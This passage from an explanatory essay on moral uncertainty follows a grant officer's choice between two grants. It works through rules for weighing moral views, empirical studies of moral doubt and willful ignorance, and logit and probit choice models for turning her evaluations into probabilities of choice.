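Multiplying out gives 7 + 28s = 12 − 12s, so 40s = 5 and s = 1/8, which means the campaign gets one eighth of the money. That division is worth 8.75 on T1 and 15 on T2, and the product is about 10.3, compared with 10 if the health programme gets everything. If Mara can't divide the money, she funds the health programme, because the campaign alone is worth nothing on T1 and so makes the product 0.

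The rule has two advantages. First, multiplying every number on T2 by ten changes the product by the same factor at every s, so the answer doesn't depend on how the two scales compare. Second, no view can get all the money just because its numbers are large. The main objection, which Moore and colleagues attribute to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, is that the rule is too conservative. Mara would give seven eighths of her money to a programme that scores lower than the campaign on average. A defender could reply that someone torn between two views wants to be conservative.

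That reply doesn't address the choice of 0 as the value of disagreement, which largely determines the answer. Suppose instead that the health programme gets all the money by default. Any money for the campaign would then be a loss on T1, so the campaign gets nothing. Or suppose that by default each view controls a share of the money equal to its credence. The campaign then starts with 30% and keeps it, because any change would be worse on one of the two views. The predictor therefore needs to know what Mara thinks would happen if she couldn't decide.

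It is natural for an agent to divide its money between moral views in proportion to its credence in each. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives the example of an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a view that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours charities for future generations. It seems reasonable for her to support both, whereas someone who averages the two views' scores, weighted by credence, will usually give everything to the option with the higher average.

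The table shows what each rule predicts for Mara.

| Weighing rule | Score of Grant A | Score of Grant B | Choice if she must pick one | Share for Grant B if she can divide the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choice-worthiness | 10 | 15 | Grant B | All |
| Most credible view | 10 | 0 | Grant A | None |
| Borda or variance voting | 0.4 | −0.4 | Grant A | None |
| Highest median | 10 | 0 | Grant A | None |
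| Nash bargaining, disagreement worth 0 | 10 | 0 | Grant A | One eighth |
| Shares in proportion to credence | – | – | No answer | 30% |

Four of the five rules that give an answer favor Grant A. This doesn't justify assigning Grant A a probability of 80%, because the number of rules philosophers have invented doesn't show how often people follow them.

### When credences depend on the situation

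All of these calculations assume that Mara's credences stay at 0.7 and 0.3 whichever grant she is considering. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, drop that assumption, arguing that some moral views are less trustworthy in some situations. A utilitarian view requires predictions about consequences, so it deserves less weight when the agent has little time to make them or the consequences are very unclear. A rule-based view deserves less weight in a situation that the rules didn't anticipate, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that forbids vehicles.

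In their model, each view gets a reliability between 0 and 1 for each option. FROBO must now choose between saving a patient in the right-hand room and saving a hospital's scarce insulin in the left-hand room. It starts with credences of 0.6 in a utilitarian view and 0.4 in a deontological one. The value of the insulin depends on how long a military blockade will last, which the robot can't work out in time, so the utilitarian view has a reliability of 0.1 for the left room. One method multiplies credence by reliability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which reduces the utilitarian credence for that room from 0.6 to 0.13. A second method takes the smaller of the two numbers before rescaling, which reduces the utilitarian credence to 0.2. The credences for the right room don't change.

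Adjustments like these could change the forecast for Mara. Suppose she trusts T2 only half as much when judging the campaign, because she finds it hard to tell what makes a hen's life better. Multiplying reduces her credence in T2 for that grant from 0.3 to about 0.18, and the campaign's average from 15 to 8.8, so she funds the health programme. Taking the smaller of 0.3 and 0.5 leaves her credence at 0.3, so she funds the campaign. If Mara already accounted for her doubt about the hens when she gave the campaign a 0.5 chance of working, the predictor should not also reduce her credence in T2, because that would count the same doubt twice.

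An agent that adjusts its credences option by option can also reject an option that all its moral views favour, so agreement among those views is not enough to predict its choice. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, both moral views favour the left room, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. After the adjustment, the left room averages 2.2 and the right room 2.61, so the robot goes right. The averages reverse the ranking because the view with the larger numbers gets most of the weight for the right room but not for the left. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

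Szabo and Modgil cite a 2014 study by Kortenkamp and Moore as evidence that relying on utilitarian calculation seems less appropriate when outcomes are uncertain, though they don't claim that people do or should adjust their credences in either of these ways. That evidence is some reason to ask Mara for her credences while she is looking at the actual grants, instead of taking them from a general questionnaire.

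### What people do when they are unsure

Theisen found that people can tell moral uncertainty from factual uncertainty, but his blame experiment suggests that they may not weigh the two alike. Participants didn't blame wrongdoers less overall for being sincerely mistaken about morality. Each participant chose five actions that they morally rejected from a list of 39, and rated how much someone was to blame for each, before and after learning more about the person. In four cases they learned that the person had a mistaken moral view, and the fifth was a control. The descriptions varied in whether the person had made a proper effort to examine the view and whether the available moral evidence was misleading. Even when both were true, blame didn't fall significantly more than in the control case.

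Participants were more forgiving when they thought the person wasn't to blame for holding the view, and when they found the moral question difficult. Whether animals matter morally is a difficult question, so participants might have been more lenient towards someone like Mara. But the experiment was about judging other people's mistakes, so it doesn't support any particular weighing rule.

People may also try to settle their doubts before they weigh anything. When Theisen asked participants how they would resolve uncertainty about values, most chose either introspection or expert advice. *Charitable Giving under Normative Uncertainty* (Costa-Gomes and Schoenegger, 2023) reports an experiment on how expert moral advice affects donations. *Moral decision-making* (Schönegger, 2023), a doctoral thesis that appears to describe the same work, reports that donors undervalued the advice, but that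 it could change their donations and make them less uncertain. The researchers allocated the advice at random, so the change can't be due to the kind of person who seeks advice.

This suggests that credences in moral views affect what people do with money, but it doesn't show how people weigh those views. If an expert raised Mara's credence in T2 from 0.3 to 0.6, she would switch to the campaign under My Favourite Theory or either voting rule. If an expert lowered it to 0.1, she would switch to the health programme under averaging. We could tell the rules apart only by the size of the change needed to make her switch.

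Moore and colleagues compared two of the formulas directly, but they asked about compromise between groups of people. Participants saw three health policies that would affect three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". In one example, one policy cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. Adding up the savings favours the first policy, by 203 to 153. Multiplying them, as in Nash's formula, favours the second, by 132,651 to 10,201.

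Each of the survey's four versions had 102 participants and collected 216 responses to cases in which the two formulas disagreed. Among participants who saw only the numbers, 116 responses (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. In versions where participants also saw charts, between 145 and 165 responses matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. The product also matched the responses better than a sum with a penalty for inequality, and better than a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group. Moore and colleagues gave similar questions to GPT-4, a language model, and its answers favoured the product even more strongly.

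People in this study clearly disliked a compromise that left one group with almost nothing. If Mara felt the same way about her moral views, she would be reluctant to fund the campaign, which is worth nothing on the view she finds more likely. But that assumption is quite uncertain. The word "compromise" may itself have encouraged participants to look for something everyone could accept. Leaving out a group of people is also unfair to them, a concern that doesn't apply to moral views. The main scenarios used groups of equal size, so they don't show how people would treat a view with 0.3 credence against one with 0.7. Participants who saw only numbers also had some trouble with the task. When both formulas agreed, they chose the right answer in just 56 of 132 responses (42%), compared with 33% for random guessing.

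Experiments on moral dilemmas come closer to a conflict inside one person. In work Theisen describes, Guzmán and colleagues (2022) let participants choose intermediate options as well as the usual extremes, and varied how many people each option would save or sacrifice. Participants often chose a compromise, and they adjusted it as the numbers changed. This counts against My Favourite Theory as a description of most people, since the stakes affected their choices. But as Theisen points out, someone might choose a compromise because she is unsure which extreme is right, or because she is sure that the compromise is right. Only the first involves weighing moral views under uncertainty, and the experiments can't distinguish the two.

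A direct test would measure people's credences and the value they place on each option under each moral view, then check which rule predicts their judgments. In *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty*, Theisen, Germar and Funke (2020) planned such a test with 200 undergraduates. They wanted to see whether multiplying the credence in each moral position by the moral value of an action under that position, then adding the results, predicts how people judge the action. Tested models of such choices were still largely missing four years later, so someone predicting a stranger's actions has no good evidence for assuming that the stranger handles moral uncertainty by averaging, voting or bargaining among moral views.

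The choice between the sum and the product often won't matter, because both give the same answer. Moore and colleagues estimated how often the two rules give different answers in three existing collections of moral questions, and got 0.7% in one, 1% in another and 15% in the third, though they describe these as ballpark figures. Mara's case is one of the minority in which the choice of rule changes the outcome.

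The predictor can learn something about her rule by asking how she would divide £80,000 between the two grants if she were allowed to. She would give the campaign all of it under averaging, £24,000 under proportional shares, and £10,000 under Nash bargaining with disagreement worth 0. She would give it nothing under My Favourite Theory, the median or any of the voting rules. If she says £40,000, she may just be splitting the money evenly, and the predictor should ask again with a campaign that would do half as much good.

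## What the agent believes will happen

The calculations so far use Mara's belief that the campaign has a 0.5 chance of working. If she put the chance at 0.2, Grant B's expected choice-worthiness would be 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, against 10 for Grant A, so she would fund the health programme if she averages over her moral views. Grant B scores 30p for any chance p, so the predicted choice switches when p is one third. Under some other weighing rules, p hardly matters. For example, if she followed T1, the view she finds more likely, she would fund the health programme even if she were certain that the campaign would work.

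### Whose probabilities to use

A predictor who used an estimate of 0.1 from similar campaigns instead of Mara's 0.5 would give Grant B a score of 3 instead of 15, and would wrongly predict that Mara would choose the health programme.

The same applies to the health programme, which Mara is sure will work. Even if the predictor knows that such programmes often fail, this doesn't affect her choice unless she knows it too. If she gave the programme only a 0.6 chance of success, Grant A would be worth 6 to her, and she would fund the campaign if she thought its chance of success was above 0.2.

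The predictor's knowledge of campaigns still helps to work out what Mara will believe when she decides. If her office sends round an evaluation a week before the decision, and it reports a success rate of one in ten, the forecast should use her belief after reading it. She might trust the evaluation only partly and settle on 0.25 instead of 0.1, but that is still low enough to change her choice.

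The list of possible outcomes should also come from the agent. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, say that outcomes should contain everything that could have value according to the agent. Suppose Mara gives the campaign a 0.25 chance of full success, worth 100 on T2, and a 0.3 chance of partial success, worth 40. A predictor who asks only about full success calculates 0.3 × 0.25 × 100 = 7.5 and forecasts that she will choose the health programme. Including partial success adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 40 = 3.6, which brings Grant B to 11.1, enough for her to choose it.

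Dietrich and Jabarian allow outcomes to include the agent's intentions and the context of the choice, as well as its consequences, so that the model can represent someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever they lead to. If Mara had promised the money to the health programme, "I broke a promise" would be an outcome of funding the campaign, with a probability of 1.

### One sum for both kinds of doubt

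Write P(Oj | x) for the probability the agent gives to outcome Oj if it chooses option x. An agent who averages over both its moral and its factual doubts gives x a score equal to the sum, over every moral view Ti and every outcome Oj, of

C(Ti) × P(Oj | x) × CWi(Oj)

For Grant B, only the combination of T2 and success has any value, so the sum is 15, as before.

The formula needs numbers from every view on a common scale, and it assumes that each view values a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes. It also multiplies the agent's credence in a view by the probability of an outcome, which is correct only if the agent thinks the outcome is equally likely whichever view is right. Dietrich and Jabarian also multiply the two in their model.

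Mara may instead think that the campaign's chance of working depends on which theory is right. She might believe that if animals count, it is because they feel a great deal, and that the public would then be easier to win over. She could give the campaign a 0.8 chance of working if T2 is right and about 0.37 if T1 is, which still averages 0.5. Grant B would then score 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24. Or she might believe that the more farm animals matter, the harder the industry will fight to prevent change. If that lowered the chance to 0.3 if T2 is right, Grant B would score 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9 and she would fund the health programme, even if she still put the overall chance at 0.5.

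A success is worth nothing on T1, so the only chance of success that affects her score is the chance given that animals count. A predictor who asks "How likely is the campaign to work?" may get the wrong number, so it is better to ask "If animals count, how likely is the campaign to work?"

### Different ways to take the average

Dietrich and Jabarian drop the assumption that, on every moral view, a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. They show that "maximise expected value" can then describe more than one rule, because it doesn't specify what the agent should take the expected value of.

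Suppose a certain success has a value of 100 under T2, but T2 is risk-averse, so a 50% chance of success has a value of only 20. In Standard Expectationalism, the agent evaluates the whole gamble under each view, then averages the results, weighted by its credence in each view. For Grant B, this gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.

In Ex-Post Expectationalism, the agent uses each view to value only outcomes that are certain, and averages over views and outcomes at once. This is the formula in the previous section, so Grant B again scores 15. Grant A scores 10 under both theories, because Mara is certain what it will do and her two views agree on its value. She therefore funds the health programme under Standard Expectationalism and the campaign under Ex-Post Expectationalism, even though her values, credences and beliefs are the same.

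Dietrich and Jabarian also define two less familiar versions, which use a "value prospect". This lists the amounts of value an option might produce and the probability of each, whether the doubt is about facts or morality. The campaign's value prospect for Mara is a 15% chance of 100 and an 85% chance of 0. In Ex-Ante Expectationalism, the agent evaluates this whole prospect under each view and averages the results. If both of Mara's views were averse to risk and valued a 15% chance of 100 at 5, Grant B would score 5. The purpose is to apply each view's attitude to risk to all the risk Mara faces, so she uses T1 to evaluate even a prospect that includes the possibility that T1 is wrong.

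Under Reverse Expectationalism, the agent treats the facts as settled and the moral question as still open. If the campaign succeeds, Mara has a 30% chance of 100, and if it fails, she has 0 for certain. The agent uses each view to evaluate what remains after each outcome, then averages over views and outcomes.

They compare the four versions using an agent who has a credence of 0.5 in each of two risk-averse views. The first option is sure to lead to an outcome that one view values at 4 and the other at 0. The second is a gamble with equal chances of an outcome that both views value at 4 and one that both value at 0. Each option therefore has an even chance of producing 4 or nothing, but the agent's uncertainty is moral in the first case and empirical in the second. Because both views are risk-averse, they value the gamble at 1 instead of its average of 2.

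| Version | What each view judges | Score if the doubt is moral | Score if the doubt is factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The option as a gamble over outcomes | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | Each certain outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | The overall value prospect | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | The moral doubt left after each outcome | 1 | 2 |

The standard version makes an agent cautious about empirical risk only, and the reverse version makes it cautious about moral risk only. The ex-ante version makes it cautious about both, and the ex-post version about neither.

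Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions of the rule agree on every option's score if and only if the agent is certain that value is of "von Neumann-Morgenstern type". A view is of this type if it values every option at the average value of its outcomes. The agent must therefore have no credence in any risk-averse or risk-seeking view. Dietrich and Jabarian doubt that many people, if any, are this certain. The proof assumes that the range of possible options is wide enough, and that each view gives the same value to any two options with the same value prospect according to that view.

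The disagreement may not affect a single choice. Under the standard version, Mara funds the campaign as long as T2 values a 50% chance of success at more than 33.3, since 0.3 × 33.3 is about 10. She may also be unsure how much risk should count, which Dietrich and Jabarian treat as another kind of moral uncertainty. If she split her 0.3 credence in T2 equally between a risk-neutral version and one that values the gamble at 20, the campaign would score 0.15 × 50 + 0.15 × 20 = 10.5 and narrowly win.

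The predictor also needs to ask about the agent's attitude to risk if the 100 came from rating a certain success. But if the agent gave it by answering questions about gambles, any aversion to risk has already lowered it. A risk-averse person would want better than a one in ten chance of success before giving up the health programme, so their answers would have given a value below 100. Reducing the value of the gamble again would count the same aversion twice.

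To find out which version describes Mara, the predictor could offer her a hypothetical choice between a campaign that is certain to work and a new health project with a 30% chance of achieving something worth 100 on both views. Each gives her a 30% chance of 100. If her views are averse to risk, the standard version predicts that she will prefer the campaign, and the reverse version that she will prefer the health project. The other two versions predict indifference. Her answer would be only a rough guide, since she might prefer the health project because she likes health projects.

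### Doubt as an excuse

So far Mara's beliefs and values have been separate inputs, except that she might think a campaign's chances depend on whether animals count. But what an agent wants can also affect how it treats its doubts. Someone who would rather keep some money has a reason to dwell on the chance that giving it away will achieve nothing.

In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) tested this with 100 Stanford students. She first found how many dollars for the American Red Cross each student valued as much as $10 for themselves. She couldn't find the amount for 42 students, because they preferred $10 for themselves even to $30 for the charity, and she excluded one more for inconsistent answers. The average for the remaining 57 was $17.30.

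She then offered these students lotteries that had a stated probability of paying out and otherwise paid nothing. Some lotteries paid the student $10, and others paid the charity the amount she had found to be equivalent. She measured how much each lottery was worth to the students by having them choose between it and a range of certain payments. Sometimes the certain payment went to the same recipient as the lottery, so the students couldn't gain at the charity's expense. At other times, one payment went to the student and the other to the charity.

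The students' attitude to risk shifted in the direction that let them keep more money. A 5% risk of paying nothing reduced the value they placed on a lottery for the charity by 8% when the alternative was also money for the charity, and by 32% when the alternative was money for themselves. A 50% risk reduced it by about 50% in the first case and 60% in the second. For a lottery that paid the students, a 50% risk reduced the value by about 50% when the alternative was also money for themselves, but by only 40% when the alternative was money for the charity.

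Distrust of the charity, or doubt that the experimenter would pay it, might explain why students gave less to it, but it can't explain why they became more tolerant of risk to their own money. Exley also found the effect among students who were deciding between themselves and another participant. The effect was stronger in students who were more selfish when there was no risk. Her main sample was small and left out the students least willing to give, though the effect was larger when she included them.

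Exley told the students the exact probabilities, so they could make excuses without holding a false belief. They gave the risk more or less weight instead. A predictor therefore can't rule out this kind of bias by checking that Mara's 0.5 is sincere, because she could believe 0.5 and still act as if the chance were lower.

### Avoiding the facts

People can also avoid information that would remove a convenient doubt. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the baseline version, they knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1, and that taking $5 would give that person $5 too. About three quarters took the $5. In another version, participants didn't know whether taking $6 would hurt or help the other person, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. According to *Willful Ignorance in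 Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), 44% chose without finding out.

Participants were significantly less generous when they could leave the consequences uncertain. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people in the baseline version had acted fairly mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. If so, a predictor relying on the baseline choices would overestimate how much those people cared about the other person's outcome.

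The result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects covering 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when participants received the information.

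Across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua examined, the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, and was 45% overall (1,492 of 3,332). Fewer people stay ignorant when the experiment shows them the information by default and, in some studies, when they choose on a separate screen whether to look. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants and ones about donations, found no effect.

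Some people stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. Grossman and Hua say that inattention, limited working memory or short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable share of these choices, and that a few people avoid the information to commit themselves to being generous. A predictor doesn't need to know the reason to predict whether someone will look, but does need it to predict what would change their behaviour, since a reminder may help someone who is inattentive but not someone who would rather not know.

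### Adjusting the forecast

The predictor should first ask whether the agent has something to gain from doubting. Mara is giving away her foundation's money, so she is more like Exley's students when only the charity's money was involved. Without a personal stake on her part, the predictor has little reason to adjust her probabilities. But if funding the campaign would anger a farming company that has offered her a job, doubt about whether the campaign will work would give her a respectable excuse not to fund it.

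Exley's results suggest roughly how large the adjustment should be. At a 50% risk, students valued the charity's lottery at about 50% of its full value when they had nothing to gain and 40% when they did, as if the chance of success had fallen by a fifth. If Mara's 0.5 fell by a fifth to 0.4, Grant B would score 12, and the forecast would still be the campaign. But if she had said 0.4, it would fall to 0.32, just under the threshold of one third. Grant B would then score 9.6, and the forecast would change. These figures come from students deciding over small sums, and the reduction may not carry over to grants, so a predictor could use them to check whether a forecast is fragile but not to set a precise probability. The adjustment should also vary with the level of risk, since a 5% risk had a much larger effect than its size suggests.

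It would be better to measure the effect in Mara herself. The predictor could ask which of the two grants she would recommend to another foundation with the same aims, where she has nothing to gain, and compare her answer with what she says about her own decision. If she recommends the campaign to the other foundation but hesitates to choose it herself, her interests may be affecting how she treats the risk. Asking only for her estimate of the campaign's chances could miss this, because she might give the same estimate in both cases.

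The predictor should be equally careful about assuming that Mara will learn what she could easily learn. If she would rather fund the health programme for her own reasons, she may never open the favourable evaluation of the campaign in her inbox, and the forecast should then use her current belief. If the chair of the board is going to read out the findings at the meeting, she can't avoid them, and the forecast should use the belief she is likely to have afterwards.

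Evidence of an agent's past generosity needs the same care. Suppose 70% of grant officers fund the less convenient project when they are shown its benefits. If they could choose not to learn the benefits, about 54% would fund it, assuming the average effect that Vu and colleagues report applies to them. That average comes mostly from simple experimental games, so the figure for grant officers could be well above or below 54%.

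## From an evaluation to a probability of choice

If Mara averages over her moral views and her beliefs about the campaign, she evaluates Grant B at 15 and Grant A at 10. She is therefore more likely to choose Grant B, the campaign, but the predictor needs a choice model to work out how likely.

Economists developed most choice models, and they call the number attached to each option its "utility". Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, apply such a model to moral uncertainty by treating choice-worthiness as utility, a change they describe as a matter of semantics. Choice-worthiness measures how strong Mara thinks the reasons for a grant are, whereas utility in a choice model measures whatever moves her to choose it. The change is therefore slightly more than semantic, because it assumes that the reasons she recognizes move her to choose.

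### Why the higher evaluation doesn't always win

Mara might evaluate the health programme lower and still fund it because she makes a mistake, such as misreading a budget or giving animals less weight that day than she usually does. She might also make no mistake, but have reasons the predictor doesn't know about. For example, she may distrust the campaign's director and never have mentioned it.

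A random utility model covers both possibilities. It adds a random amount, called noise or error, to each evaluation and assumes the agent picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927, with each person drawing a new set of values at random for every decision. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden points out that this is formally equivalent to drawing one person at random from a population whose members have different but fixed values. A single choice therefore can't show which account is right.

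The two accounts do make different predictions about repeated choices. Suppose the probability that Mara funds the campaign is 0.92, and she faces the same decision twice. If the randomness comes from fresh errors each time, the probability that she funds it both times is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. If it comes from a fixed opinion that the predictor can't see, she will make the same choice twice, so the probability that she funds it both times is still 0.92. The source of the randomness also affects how to improve the forecast. Giving Mara more time to think would make her more predictable if she is prone to errors, but if she has a hidden opinion, the predictor would need to ask her more questions.

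### Deriving the logit model from random utility

The standard choice model, logit, follows from a particular assumption about the noise. Write V for an evaluation and ε for the noise added to it. Mara picks Grant B if

V(B) + ε(B) > V(A) + ε(A)

Logit assumes that the two noise terms are independent and that each follows a type I extreme value distribution, whose density is a lopsided bell curve. The probability that a noise term is below x is exp(−e^(−βx)), where β is the precision. The larger β is, the less the noise varies.

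Let d be the gap V(B) − V(A), and suppose that Grant B's noise is x. Mara picks Grant B if Grant A's noise is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−β(x + d))). Writing t for e^(−βx) simplifies this to exp(−t × e^(−βd)). As x varies over its distribution, t takes positive values with density e^(−t). Averaging over t gives the integral, from 0 to infinity, of

e^(−t) × exp(−t × e^(−βd)) = exp(−t(1 + e^(−βd)))

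The integral equals 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd)), so

P(B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V(B) − V(A))))

With more options, the probability of each one is e^(βV) for that option divided by the sum of e^(βV) over all of them.

The extreme value distribution is used because it produces this formula, not because human error has been found to follow it. According to McFadden, it is the only distribution of independent, identically distributed noise that does so. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which leads to a model called probit. For a choice between two options, the two models give similar probabilities. At a precision of 0.5, logit gives Grant B a probability of 0.924, and probit with noise of the same variance gives 0.916.

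### Deriving it from Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom, as stated in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024), relates choices from a menu of options to choices from any smaller menu taken from it. The probability of choosing an option from the full menu equals the probability of choosing it from the smaller menu, multiplied by the probability that a choice from the full menu falls within the smaller one.

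If the smaller menu contains two options, the axiom implies that the odds between them don't depend on what else is on offer. We can pick any option as a reference, give it a strength of 1, and give every other option a strength, v, equal to the odds of choosing it over the reference. On any menu that includes the reference, each option's probability is v times the reference's probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each option's probability is its v divided by the sum of the strengths on that menu. Writing v as e^(βV) turns this into logit.

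The axiom places no restriction on choice probabilities in a menu of two, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note, so it can't justify a forecast about Mara's two grants. It also doesn't specify how an option's strength depends on its evaluation. If strength equaled the evaluation, Grant B's probability would be 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. But the zero on Mara's scale is arbitrary, and adding 100 to both evaluations would change the probability to 115 ÷ 225, or 0.51. The exponential form avoids this problem because its probabilities depend only on the gap between the evaluations.

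### Precision and the scale of values

The table applies logit to Mara's two grants. The noise column uses a formula from TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, which gives the variance of each noise term as π² ÷ (6β²). The last column assumes that she values a successful campaign at 60 instead of 100, so Grant B's evaluation is 9.

| Precision β | Typical size of the noise (standard deviation) | P(Grant B) at 15 against 10 | P(Grant B) at 9 against 10 |
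|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Mara would be equally likely to choose either grant at a precision of zero, and would always choose the one with the higher evaluation at infinite precision. In between, the threshold of 67 for the value of a success is where the probability passes 0.5, so if the predictor places her just on the wrong side of it, the forecast is only slightly wrong.

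Stated values alone never determine the probability, because the meaning of the precision depends on the scale of the values. Evaluations of 30 and 20 with a precision of 0.25 also give Grant B a probability of 0.92. As with the weights estimated from hypothetical choices, an analyst can infer only the product of precision and value from Mara's behaviour. Analysts therefore commonly set the precision to 1, as the transport researcher Michel Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, and include its effect in the weights. That works when they estimate the weights from choices, but Mara's 15 and 10 come from her answers to questions, which have their own scale.

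For the same reason, a precision that suits one weighing rule may not suit another. If Mara follows the most credible view, Grant A scores 10 and Grant B scores 0, and a precision of 0.5 gives Grant A a probability of 0.99. Under variance voting, the scores are 0.4 and −0.4, and the same precision gives Grant A a probability of only 0.60. The probability is lower because the scores are smaller, not because voting makes people less decisive.

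To estimate the precision, the predictor needs a record of Mara's choices between options that she has evaluated on the same scale. Suppose she has made 20 such choices, each with a gap of 5, and has taken the higher-rated grant 16 times. The odds were 4 to 1, so the best estimate of β is ln 4 ÷ 5, or about 0.28. With only 20 choices, a rough 95% interval for β runs from 0.06 to 0.50, which corresponds to a probability between 0.57 and 0.92 that she funds the campaign.

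If the gaps vary, the predictor can estimate β by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the whole record most probable. McFadden notes that this search is easy with logit because the likelihood never has more than one peak. If Mara had taken the higher-rated grant all 20 times, the likelihood would have no peak, because a larger β would always fit better. The predictor would then have to limit β using judgment or the records of other grant officers.

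The record should consist of real choices if the forecast is about a real choice. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, warns that people may value options differently when a choice is hypothetical. Mara may also answer a questionnaire carelessly and study a real application for days, which would make her precision higher at work. Low precision only moves the forecast towards 0.5, so it can't represent a bias that always pushes her in the same direction.

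### When two options are nearly the same

Suppose the health programme now has two versions that differ only in which of two similar clinics would run it. Mara values each version at 10 and can still fund only one grant. At a precision of 0.5, logit lowers the campaign's probability from 0.92 to 0.86, though nothing relevant has changed. With ten versions, the probability would be 0.55.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's model in 1960. In the usual example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between driving and the blue bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally popular, so the model predicts that only a third of commuters will now drive. But the drivers have no reason to change, so half of commuters would still drive and the bus passengers would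 split between the two colours.

The error comes from assuming independent noise, which gives every extra version its own chance of ranking highest. If a recent epidemic has made Mara keener on health than her stated values suggest, it affects both clinic versions equally. Independence would be reasonable if the versions differed in ways she might care about. Betancourt makes the same point about buses, noting that a second bus that shortened the wait could persuade some drivers to switch.

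Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help. McFadden, drawing on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, shows that any model that uses only the average value of each option, and ignores how similar the options are, has the same flaw. A model with independent normal noise therefore has it too. When the versions are practically identical, the predictor can treat them as one option. When they are similar but not identical, there are two main remedies.

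Nested logit puts similar options in a group, or nest, with its own precision, β(nest), for choices within it. Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit* that a nest of two options with the same value V is worth V + ln 2 ÷ β(nest) in the choice between nests. The extra term is the benefit of being able to pick whichever option looks better when the choice is made. If the clinics differ so little that the precision within the nest is 5, the extra term is 0.14 and the campaign's probability stays at 0.92. If that precision is 0.5, the same as for the choice between the nest and the campaign, the extra term is 1.39 and the probability falls to 0.86, as in ordinary logit.

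The predictor has to decide on the nests and estimate an extra precision for each one, which requires data on choices between similar options as well as dissimilar ones. Some options also don't fit in a single nest. For example, a programme that vaccinates livestock against a disease that also infects people resembles both of Mara's grants.

Probit can handle overlapping similarities, because the noise terms can be correlated to any degree. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Hausman and Wise, 1978) proposed a practical way to estimate such a model. If the noise for the two clinic versions is perfectly correlated, adding the second version doesn't change the campaign's probability.

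Probit used to take a lot of computing time because it has no simple formula for more than two options. In 1976 McFadden considered the calculation demanding for four or five options and impractical for more. In a later review of a textbook by Kenneth Train, he credited simulation methods with removing the computational barriers. Probit still needs a lot of data. Ten options have 45 pairs, each with its own correlation, and one person's past choices are rarely enough to estimate them all. In practice, the predictor would have to assume values for most of them.

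A milder flaw of logit is that it never gives an option a probability of zero. At a precision of 0.1, a third grant that Mara considers worthless would still have a 12% chance of being chosen. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm describe two-stage models in which the agent first discards some options, for instance any below a certain value, and logit applies only to the rest. A predictor can do the same by removing any grant that Mara would never consider.

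### When the agent can refuse to choose

Logit divides all the probability among the grants, but Mara might put off the decision. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. Some participants had to pick a patient, while others could say they would flip a coin.

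In the first experiment, 62 participants who could choose to flip a coin and 60 who had to pick a patient answered the same 15 questions. The first group chose the coin 275 times out of 930, or 30%. The second group picked the more popular patient 83% of the time. Discarding the first group's coin flips would predict 89%, and splitting them equally between the patients would predict 77%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods (p < 0.01), though the test pools several answers from each person, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many of the participants who chose the coin therefore seem to have had a preference they were reluctant to act on.

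This is clearest when the options differ only slightly. When two patients were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four, participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who were allowed to flip a coin did so. A predictor who estimated precision from the forced choices would wrongly conclude that people felt strongly about a difference of one drink a week.

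The second experiment tested explanations of indecision, using 40 comparisons per person. Each model included a score for indecision as well as one for each patient, and applied logit to all three. In one model, people are undecided when the patients' values are close; in others, when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when neither is better in every respect. McElfresh and colleagues fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half.

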